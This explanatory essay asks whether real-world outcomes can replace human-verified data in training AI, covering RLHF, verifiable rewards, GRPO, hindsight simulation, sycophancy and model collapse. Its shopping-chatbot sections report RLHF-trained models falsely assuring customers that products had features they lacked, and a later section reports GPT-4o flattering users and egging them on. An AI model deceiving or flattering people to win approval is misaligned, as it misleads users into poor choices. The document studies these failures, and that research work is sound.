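# Can feedback from real-world outcomes replace human-verified data in training AI systems?

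## What is grounded feedback, and what would it replace?

Grounded feedback is a training signal that comes from real-world outcomes or a sound mechanical check, rather than from anyone's opinion of the output. Examples include a program passing its tests and a forecast coming true. For years, AI developers relied mostly on human-verified data, which is material that a person has checked for correctness or quality, such as demonstrations, ratings, answer keys and expert labels.

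*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" as an example. A developer who wants a model to answer it well could ask sleep doctors to write advice and train the model to imitate it. She could show raters pairs of answers and reward the kind they prefer. Or she could have people follow the model's advice for a month, measure their sleep, and reward the advice given to people whose sleep improved.

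Lambert gives two possible answers about how to sleep better. One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The other spreads similar advice, with additions such as morning light, over headings and lists. Raters may well prefer the longer answer, and they may be right, but they are judging the text before anyone has tried the advice. Measuring how people sleep after getting the advice would give better evidence, but it would take a month, and people sleep badly for many unrelated reasons.

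### How the training works

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model does little besides continue text. Lambert tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining alone, giving it the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. To get a model that answers questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions with good answers.

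In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. For chat models, the reward has usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people would prefer. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without further human input, though its scores are still predictions of what people would prefer.

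*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. A verifiably correct answer receives a fixed positive reward, and any other answer receives zero. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, a short program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code against tests. No such function exists for a request to explain opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, because no single answer is correct and the explanation should be clear and helpful. So far, developers have more often added RLVR to RLHF than replaced one with the other. Even DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made RLVR popular, had a final training stage that combined verifiable rewards with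 reward models of human preference.

Many experiments with outcome rewards use one particular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and each answer *i* gets a reward *rᵢ*. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

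This number, the advantage, applies to every token in the answer. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with limits on how much the model can change. Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The older method needed a second large model to estimate the expected reward, but this method uses the group's average instead.

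If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so when bad reasoning ends in a lucky guess, training reinforces the bad reasoning too.

GRPO works with rewards from any source. The rewards in the original experiments came from a learned reward model rather than a rule. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

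### Silver and Sutton's argument

The best-known case for training AI on outcomes rather than opinions is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by two reinforcement learning researchers. David Silver was instrumental in AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether a health assistant's advice or a proposed experiment is good before anyone has acted on it. A system that learns from such judgements cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate, so its performance usually meets an "impenetrable ceiling". A grounded reward goes to whatever works, even if no one saw beforehand why it would.

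"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes rewarding a health assistant for a combination of resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity, and a language tutor for exam results. An agent trying to reduce global warming might be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels, and one looking for a stronger material based on tensile strength in a simulator. The paper also argues that a system trained to reason like the experts of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms. People moved beyond such explanations by running experiments and revising their principles, which a system that only imitates experts cannot do.

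Human raters limit a system to solutions they can recognise as good, but people can often recognise a solution they could never have produced. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. The limit therefore matters little for a working website, but it is serious for a new diet, which anybody can propose in a sentence and which, as Wei says, would take years to verify.

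Silver and Sutton's strongest evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The health, tutoring and climate examples are proposals with no comparable experiment behind them.

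Silver and Sutton would still use feedback from people. Someone who reports whether a cake tasted good, how tired they felt after exercise or how much a headache hurts is giving grounded feedback, because the report describes a consequence. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it. Similarly, a person who followed sleep advice gives grounded feedback by reporting that they woke up rested, but not by saying that the advice looks sensible. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Silver and Sutton include likes in their list of available signals, but a reader who likes a piece of sleep advice before trying it has experienced only the text.

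Users would also choose the goal. In the scheme they sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns a reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's later satisfaction would then be used to adjust how these measures are combined, since a step count can rise without anyone getting fitter. They hope that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning," though the human data would still determine the goal of that learning.

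Sutton put the case more sharply in a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he said that moving knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit and that many of the good data sources were used up. He argued that models that depend on human data lack goals and rewards and cannot confirm facts for themselves, so new data has to come from an agent's interaction with the world. This describes a model fresh from pretraining well but is less fair to the models of 2026. Lambert calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of frontier training, and RLVR supplies the kind of reward Sutton finds missing, at least in mathematics and code.

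In August he criticized synthetic data, which is training data generated by models. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* (2026) gives several of his reasons, which are separate from the worry about model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when successive generations of models train on model output. One reason, which applies well beyond synthetic data, is that somebody has to decide what to generate, and that decision reintroduces human judgement.

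### From proof checks to people's lives

Outcomes vary widely in how useful they are for training. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution takes seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. He acknowledges that a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular, which weakens this evidence. The list is still useful for comparing signals, and the common ones range roughly from cheap, quick and clean to expensive, slow and noisy.

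| Signal | Usual wait | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof check | Seconds to minutes | Computing | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
| Program run | Seconds to hours | Computing, writing tests | Tests miss faults |
| Simulation | Seconds to days | Computing, building the simulator | The simulator leaves out part of the world |
| Laboratory measurement | Hours to months | Staff, materials, equipment | Instrument error, failed runs |
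| Resolved event | Days to years | Waiting | Chance: each event happens once |
| Effect on a person's life | Weeks to decades | Trials with many people | Everything else going on in that life |

The order is not strict. Scoring a forecast costs almost nothing once the event has happened, but a forecast of next year's election can't be scored until then, and a single dry day does not show that a 70% forecast of rain was bad. Simulation can stand in for slower signals, but Sutton considers the loss of accuracy severe. On a podcast covered by The Next Web, he said that any simulation of an infinitely complex world is "microscopic".

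Speed matters in GRPO because the method needs so many scores. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers to each, so a single pass through them requires about nine million scores, which a computer can supply. With sleep advice, a group of 64 answers would mean 64 different plans for the same person, who could follow only one in any given month. The developer would have to spread the plans over many people, and the differences between the people would then obscure many of the differences between the plans.

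Mistakes can also do damage. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion of whether such a system could learn to steer the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said an error would send protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer expected reinforcement learning to do well where trials are fast and essentially free, which physical experiments never are. Silver, on the same panel, agreed that it should be used where mistakes are small.

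### Four jobs for human-verified data

Human-verified data has more than one use, and "substitute" can mean replacing it in any of them. One use is to supply content, such as the facts about caffeine and body clocks that the model can absorb from the doctors' written advice. Developers have already replaced a lot of this material, though more with synthetic data than with outcomes. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in 2022 from about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. *Tulu 3* used about a million two years later, most of them written by other models.

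People also grade a model's answers, and grounded feedback could replace them in that job. If a model gives sleep advice, for example, a sleep tracker could take over from human raters, though its feedback would be slow and noisy. People would still have to set the goal, because sleep data can't determine whether hours asleep matter more than feeling rested. They would also have to audit the tracker. It may record an hour of lying still as an hour of sleep, and a model rewarded on its readings could learn to recommend lying still. To detect this, a person has to compare a sample of the readings with a more reliable measure. A simple yes or no to whether grounded feedback can replace human-verified data would therefore be incomplete, because it might replace nearly all the human grading in a field but none of the goal-setting.

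Answer keys are hard to classify. A program can compare a model's answer with 77 almost instantly and without anyone's opinion, but somebody wrote 77 in the key. Wei describes keys and test suites as work that people do in advance to make checking trivial. This saves a lot of work, because one entry can grade every answer the model gives to that problem, and Lambert notes that RLVR may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Not all verifiable rewards need a key. Lambert's team first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but that name fits code poorly because a test can accept many different correct programs. Somebody still has to write the test, or at least decide that it tests the right thing.

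Whether an answer key counts as grounded depends on where its answers come from. A key that gives 77 as the sum of the primes below 20 stores the result of a mechanical check, which anyone can repeat with a computer. The key to a medical exam may store what a panel of doctors believed when they wrote it. A program applies both keys in the same way, and the rewards look identical during training. If the doctors were wrong, the model would earn full marks for repeating their mistake, and nothing in the training would reveal it.

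## When is an observed outcome a better label than a person's judgement?

To find out how far expert judgements, such as those in the doctors' exam key, can be trusted, researchers have to compare them with outcomes for the same cases. They have done this for shopping advice, research ideas and X-rays of painful knees. Each time, the outcomes revealed errors in the judgements, although the outcomes all had problems of their own.

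### Shopping advice, rated before and after the purchase

A person who rates advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the guess depends partly on the advice. If a shop's chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who believes the claim will expect to enjoy the television and rate the chatbot highly. Training on such ratings rewards any answer that raises expectations, whether or not it is true.

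Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the two kinds of rating formally. Let U be the customer's utility, which is the sum of the benefits that follow the conversation, with later ones counting for less. Then:

Foresight value = expected U, given what the customer believes after the conversation

Hindsight value = expected U, given a model of the world that has not seen the conversation

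A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the customer believes, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a better choice. The proposed method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), therefore delays the rating until the rater has seen a consequence. Letting real people make bad purchases would be expensive and ethically doubtful, so a language model simulates the customer and the consequence, then gives the rating.

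The main experiment is set in an online shop. Each scenario has three products, each with a price and eight features that are listed as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees the whole list, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about the products. The customer has one firm requirement and usually wants the cheapest product that meets it. Two other settings use restaurants and online courses. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. For each setting, Llama-3.1-70B also compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 preferences for training. In the RLHF version, it chose the better conversation straight away. In the main RLHS version, it was first told whether the chosen product met the requirement, which the experimenters call partial hindsight.

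They then scored the customer's choice by a fixed rule:

- no purchase: U = 0
- a product that fails the requirement: U = −1
- a product that meets it: U = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid

In one test scenario, a customer needed a television that could play 3D films. Two sets that could do so cost $1,475 and $1,807. A third cost $953, and its listing did not mention 3D. Buying the $1,475 set would score 1, and buying the $1,807 set would score about 0.82. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three sets could play 3D films and that the $953 set was the cheapest. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that the listing for the $953 set did not specify whether it could play them, and recommended the $1,475 set.

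The average results followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) reached a satisfaction score of 0.97, but its customers' true utility fell to −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight training (RLHS), satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was +0.18, still far below the 1 that a perfect adviser would earn. In the restaurant and course settings, too, RLHF raised immediate satisfaction but lowered utility, while RLHS raised utility.

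Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Their immediate ratings were similar, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the RLHF version and 3.69 for the RLHS version. After the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 for RLHF and 3.71 for RLHS. Utility was −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS, and 64% of buyers using the RLHF version chose to return the product, compared with 23% of those using the RLHS version. The ratings came from real people, but the purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the median session lasted under five minutes.

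*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, tested how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, before and after RLHF on immediate ratings. When the listing did not specify whether the product had the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the feature was listed as absent, they rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also tested the model on the same facts with multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave each answer. After RLHF, its claims to customers matched those probabilities less closely, so the researchers concluded that training had made the model less likely to report the truth, rather than less able to identify it.

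Some of this carried over to other tasks, although the models had trained only on shopping. On HaluEval, a benchmark that includes spotting invented answers to questions, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.57, the RLHF version 0.50 and the RLHS version 0.58, so hindsight training avoided the drop that RLHF caused. On the hallucination tasks in a second benchmark, TrustLLM, the averages were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50, a modest gain for hindsight training.

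### Is a simulated outcome enough?

A language model invented the consequences, so they may not count as outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator does not have to be accurate, because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by misleading anyone. They tested this by replacing the 70B simulator with the small model they were training. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

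That is good evidence about shopping, but shopping is easy to simulate. The product list states whether a television has 8K resolution, and the simulator only has to report it. A simulator for sleep advice would have to predict how a month of earlier bedtimes would affect a particular person. Simulation can stop a chatbot from exploiting what the rater doesn't know, but it can't supply facts missing from the simulator. If the simulator reproduced a false belief held by the doctors who wrote the exam key, it would reward advice based on that belief, and the model would learn the error without any incentive to deceive.

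The check on the simulated customer is also weaker than it looks, because it covered only ten scenarios. The simulated customer's preferences matched the majority of 30 people in all ten, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. But one that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

One failure would have happened with real purchases too. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only the $950 machine qualified. The customer bought it and it had adjustable racks, so the outcome looked good, but using it would teach the customer nothing about the $770 machine. A person reading the product list would notice the omission at once. The experimenters could also show the simulated customer the full list, which they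 call oracle hindsight, but nobody can see what every alternative treatment or career would have led to.

### Research ideas, scored before and after the experiments

In an earlier experiment, experts had judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea without revealing its source. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. Each researcher had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in the code and a short paper. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers. The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers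 carried out the ideas.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up scoring lower on all four. The firmest result here is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it is not statistically significant on any measure when each idea is given one average score. Even within each group, the first scores predicted the later ones poorly, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to end up exciting them less.

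The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that it was "entirely possible that the proposed method is ineffective". Afterwards, they could see whether the method beat a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few had mentioned when reading the proposals. Some AI ideas had also included plans for studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out the six affected ideas did not change the conclusions.

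The later scores are still opinions, though from people who had seen results, and the results may not explain the whole drop. The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, which an experiment would not be expected to change. Perhaps the finished paper made it clearer how ordinary an idea was, or perhaps disappointment with the results lowered every score. The measured performance of each method would be a cleaner signal, and a model could train on it directly. The agent also ran on a model from 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models' ideas, but the weakness it revealed in the reviewers does not depend on which model wrote the proposal.

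Observing the outcomes was expensive. The researchers received $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea before computing costs, and worked about 4,400 hours in total. Expert reviews of the finished work took under an hour each. At this pace, one GRPO group of 64 ideas would need about 6,600 hours of work before it could be used to train the model.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

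Radiologists grade arthritis in a knee from 0 to 4 by the damage visible on an X-ray, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago with white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

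In 2021, researchers tested the second explanation by training a neural network on what patients said about their pain. They used 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. Patients had answered questions about how much a knee hurt during activities such as straightening it fully, and their answers gave a score from 0 to 100. The network learned to predict this score from the X-ray alone, and the researchers tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

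Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among knees with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and education (30% against 8%). Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have had a visible cause in the knee that the standard grade didn't capture.

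Pain is a reasonable test of both the network's score and the radiologists' grade, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement, and that operation is meant to relieve pain. The test may still favour the network, which was trained to predict pain, while the radiologists were grading damage. If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for the operation would rise from 11% to 22%. Whether those patients would benefit is still a prediction, because nobody has tested it by operating on them.

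A more serious worry is that the network may have learned to predict pain from clues unrelated to the knee. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes models trained on the same collection of X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and they did better than chance at both. Given one patient who avoided beer and one who did not, the model correctly told them apart about 73% of the time. Knees do not show what people eat or drink, so the models must have used other clues, such as differences between X-ray machines or clinics. A network that predicts pain could do the same if patients at one clinic were both poorer and in more pain.

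The pain researchers had partly dealt with this. They trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade. Differences between sites may explain some of the original 43%, but they can't explain most of the network's advantage. The network still captured only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, while the grades captured 10%, and the researchers could not say which features of the image it relied on.

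The pain scores are grounded feedback in Silver and Sutton's sense, like a report of a headache, whereas the radiologist estimates the severity of the disease from an image. If the patient said that surgery would help, she would be predicting too, and her opinion would have no special authority. Outcomes can also be biased, so a patient's report is not necessarily fair because it comes from experience.

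The radiologists' labels also helped the network learn to predict pain. Pain was the main label, but during training the network had to predict the radiologists' grade as well, along with 18 other features they had marked on the images, such as bony growths. The researchers added these targets to steer the network towards medically meaningful patterns.

### Approval is still an opinion

A thumbs-up in ChatGPT usually records a reaction to the text alone, as do the likes on Silver and Sutton's list of signals. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which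 had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI then relied on the same kind of evidence in the update's final tests. It gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

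The experts had noticed more than the clicks could show, but none of them explicitly flagged flattery, and OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for it. The company did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so the case is weaker evidence than the shopping experiment, where only the timing of the rating differed. It is still useful because the same failure appeared in a product that 500 million people were using each week.

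*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in a larger set of conversations. It studied how Anthropic's Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that somebody was persecuting them or by writing messages for them to send to a partner word for word. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at a higher rate than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

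OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting helps, as the shopping experiment showed, provided that the later question is about the consequence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with AI systems that either sought a personal relationship with the user or avoided one. People felt slightly more positive while talking to the first kind, by 2.5 percentage points, but the effect faded with repeated use, and a month of it brought no improvement in their psychological and social health. To learn the outcome after a month, a developer has to ask users how they are, because asking whether they still enjoy the chats only collects another approval rating.

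*Tailored to you* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Developers could ask users whether they followed such advice, which a thumbs-up button doesn't record.

### When judgement is the better label

Outcomes provide little information about rare harms. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, in fewer than one in 1,000. If a harm follows one answer in 1,000, about 94% of GRPO groups of 64 answers will contain no case of it, and the model will learn nothing about the harm from those groups. A trial of 3,000 conversations with no cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. With hundreds of millions of users, a rate that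 low could still mean many people are harmed.

A reader can recognise a dangerous answer before it hurts a user. The researchers found their cases in roughly this way. They could seldom see what users went on to do, so they had software rate each conversation for its potential to mislead, using definitions they had written. These ratings are judgements, and some of the flagged conversations will have done no harm. But they provide a label for every conversation, while actual harm would provide labels for very few, and the developer would rarely hear of it.

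Long delays cause a different problem. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a health outcome that takes a year to appear would describe a model that the company had already replaced several times. Stopping early is risky too. Liang and colleagues calculated how wrong a comparison between two policies can be if the rater sees only the first N steps of what follows:

Largest possible error = γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

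Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible at each step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the total cannot exceed 10. The error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but is below 0.05 after 50. A rater would need less than two months to observe 50 steps if each step is a day, but half a century if each is a year. A doctor's prediction may be wrong, but it is available now and can draw on what happened to earlier patients.

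Some actions are too dangerous to try. Before releasing its most advanced models, OpenAI checks whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and it has testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also tests how models answer questions about suicide. A developer could learn which of two answers is safer by giving each to thousands of suicidal people and counting the deaths, but no one should run that experiment. Clinicians therefore have to decide beforehand which answers are acceptable.

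## Why do models trained on their own output drift into fluent error, and what stops them?

Collecting real-world outcomes and hiring experts are both expensive, so developers also train models on synthetic data, which models can generate for almost nothing. A model trained this way can keep sounding right after it starts getting facts wrong. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this process by repeatedly training Gemma 3 1B, a small model with a billion parameters, on its own writing.

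They started with 8,000 Wikipedia passages, each 64 tokens long. In each round, or generation, they replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages with continuations written by the latest model, then trained the model briefly on the resulting text. They ran about 15 generations. After each one, they tested the model on 100 four-choice questions from each of five subjects, such as world religions and US history. Guessing would score 25%.

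They divide the decline into three stages:

- Stage A, knowledge preservation: the model answers reliably and in the right format.
- Stage B, knowledge collapse: accuracy falls, but the model still picks one of the options and still gives it a high probability.
- Stage C, instruction-following collapse: accuracy is close to guessing (28% or less) and the output makes no sense.

The model reached stage B only in the later generations with 25% synthetic text, about halfway through with 50%, and early with 100%. With 100%, it then went on to stage C.

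One history question was about what the Spanish wanted in America, according to a passage on Hernando Cortés. In the 25% run, the original model chose the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. Six generations later, the model chose the wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.936, and still cited the passage as evidence, adding that "the text explicitly states" this. In the 100% run, the model was producing repetitive gibberish by generation 10, to which it assigned a probability of 0.002.

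In the 100% run, the model became much worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but between generations 5 and 10 it predicted its own text about as well as before. Testing it only on its own text would therefore have shown little of the decline.

The study is limited to one small model and 500 questions. It had no run with 0% synthetic text, so some of the decline may come from repeatedly retraining a question-answering model on encyclopedia passages. The results also depended on the prompt. On US history, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but not until generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. One table also lists two different answers to the Cortés question from the model before retraining, even though that model should have been the same in every run. The most dependable result is that, across the three runs, more synthetic text brought a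 faster decline.

### What goes wrong when a model copies itself

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the concept of model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) recounts one of their examples, in which a bell curve is fitted to some data and each later curve is fitted to data drawn from the one before. The curve's width shrinks towards zero while its centre wanders away from the true one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image generators and language models, which produce less variety and fewer rare cases in each round.

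Copying is harmless if the copy is perfect. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a new model R that trains on unlimited text from an old model Q. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

Average loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's output is, and the new model can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model is from the old one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are the same. The best possible new model is therefore an exact copy of the old one, without anything lost or learned.

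The damage starts because real samples are finite. Suppose a model produces item *i* with probability *qᵢ*. Its diversity can be defined as the chance that two of its outputs differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If we draw N outputs and use their frequencies as the next model, then on average:

Diversity of the next model = (1 − 1/N) × diversity of this one

With 100 samples per generation, each generation loses 1% of the remaining diversity, so half is gone after 69 generations. With 10,000 samples, losing half takes about 6,900 generations.

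Rare items disappear first. An item that makes up 1% of the output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never come back. Ordinary grammar appears in almost every sentence and the date of a minor battle in very few, which is probably one reason models lose facts before fluency. Another result from Keisha and colleagues fits this explanation. When they used only Wikipedia passages related to world religions, which made facts about religion common in every sample, accuracy on that subject fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84.

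Sampling explains only part of the drift. Zenil and colleagues point out that their formula describes resampling, not the training of neural networks. Keisha and colleagues mention two other sources of error: a model may be too small to represent everything in its training data, and training favours patterns that are easy to learn.

A model that loses variety may settle on a right answer or a wrong one. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows how likely each outcome is. In the simplest case it studies, resampling favors no answer, so the chance that an answer eventually replaces all the others equals its share at the start. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 30%, then after enough generations it will give the same answer every time, with a 30% chance that this is the wrong one.

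Across many such questions, 70% of the answers would still be correct, so by that measure the model would be no worse than before. But it would no longer be calibrated, because it would give its wrong answers with the same complete certainty as its right ones. Its score on a test that counts only its most likely answer would also fall, from 100% to 70% on these questions.

### How much outside data is enough?

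The obvious remedy is to keep adding data from outside the loop. Zenil and colleagues represent this with a simple mixture:

Q(t+1) = aP + (1 − a)Q(t)

P is the distribution that the model ought to match, Q(t) is the model after t rounds, and *a* is the share of outside data in that round. Subtracting P from both sides gives:

Q(t+1) − P = (1 − a)(Q(t) − P)

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a. If the share a stays constant, even at 1%, the error shrinks toward zero. It may not if the share keeps falling, as it might if synthetic text were filling up the web.

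If a = 1/(t+2), the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The fraction of the initial error left after t rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which comes to 1/(t+1) and goes to zero. If a = 1/(t+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the remaining fraction is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below one half. Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 50% when it should be 10%, an error of 40 percentage points:

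| Rounds | Error if a = 1/(t+2) | Error if a = 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 9 | 4 | 22 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 20.2 |
| Without end | 0 | 20 |

The share of outside data shrinks towards zero in both columns, but whether the model recovers depends on what those shares add up to. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds about 0.64, which is too little correction to remove the error.

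This calculation assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, the outside data must also make up for random losses from sampling, which it can do if the number of outside items per round also keeps growing. For example, the first round could use four items, two of them from outside, and the 99th could use 10,000, with 100 from outside. The outside share would fall from 50% to 1%, but the number of outside items would grow 50-fold.

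The work by Jangjoo and colleagues, published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, seems to require far less outside data. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, a single human-made data point can prevent collapse even if a model generated all the other data. The mathematics supports a version of this claim. In each round, the model generates M samples and the experimenter adds m samples from outside. Collapse is certain when m = 0, but the models in several of the examples avoid it when m = 1, however large M is.

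That is surprising, because in ordinary statistics one item among a billion makes no difference. It works here because a larger sample size M dilutes the outside item but also reduces the chance loss of diversity that causes collapse. The item's influence and the loss of diversity shrink at the same rate as M grows.

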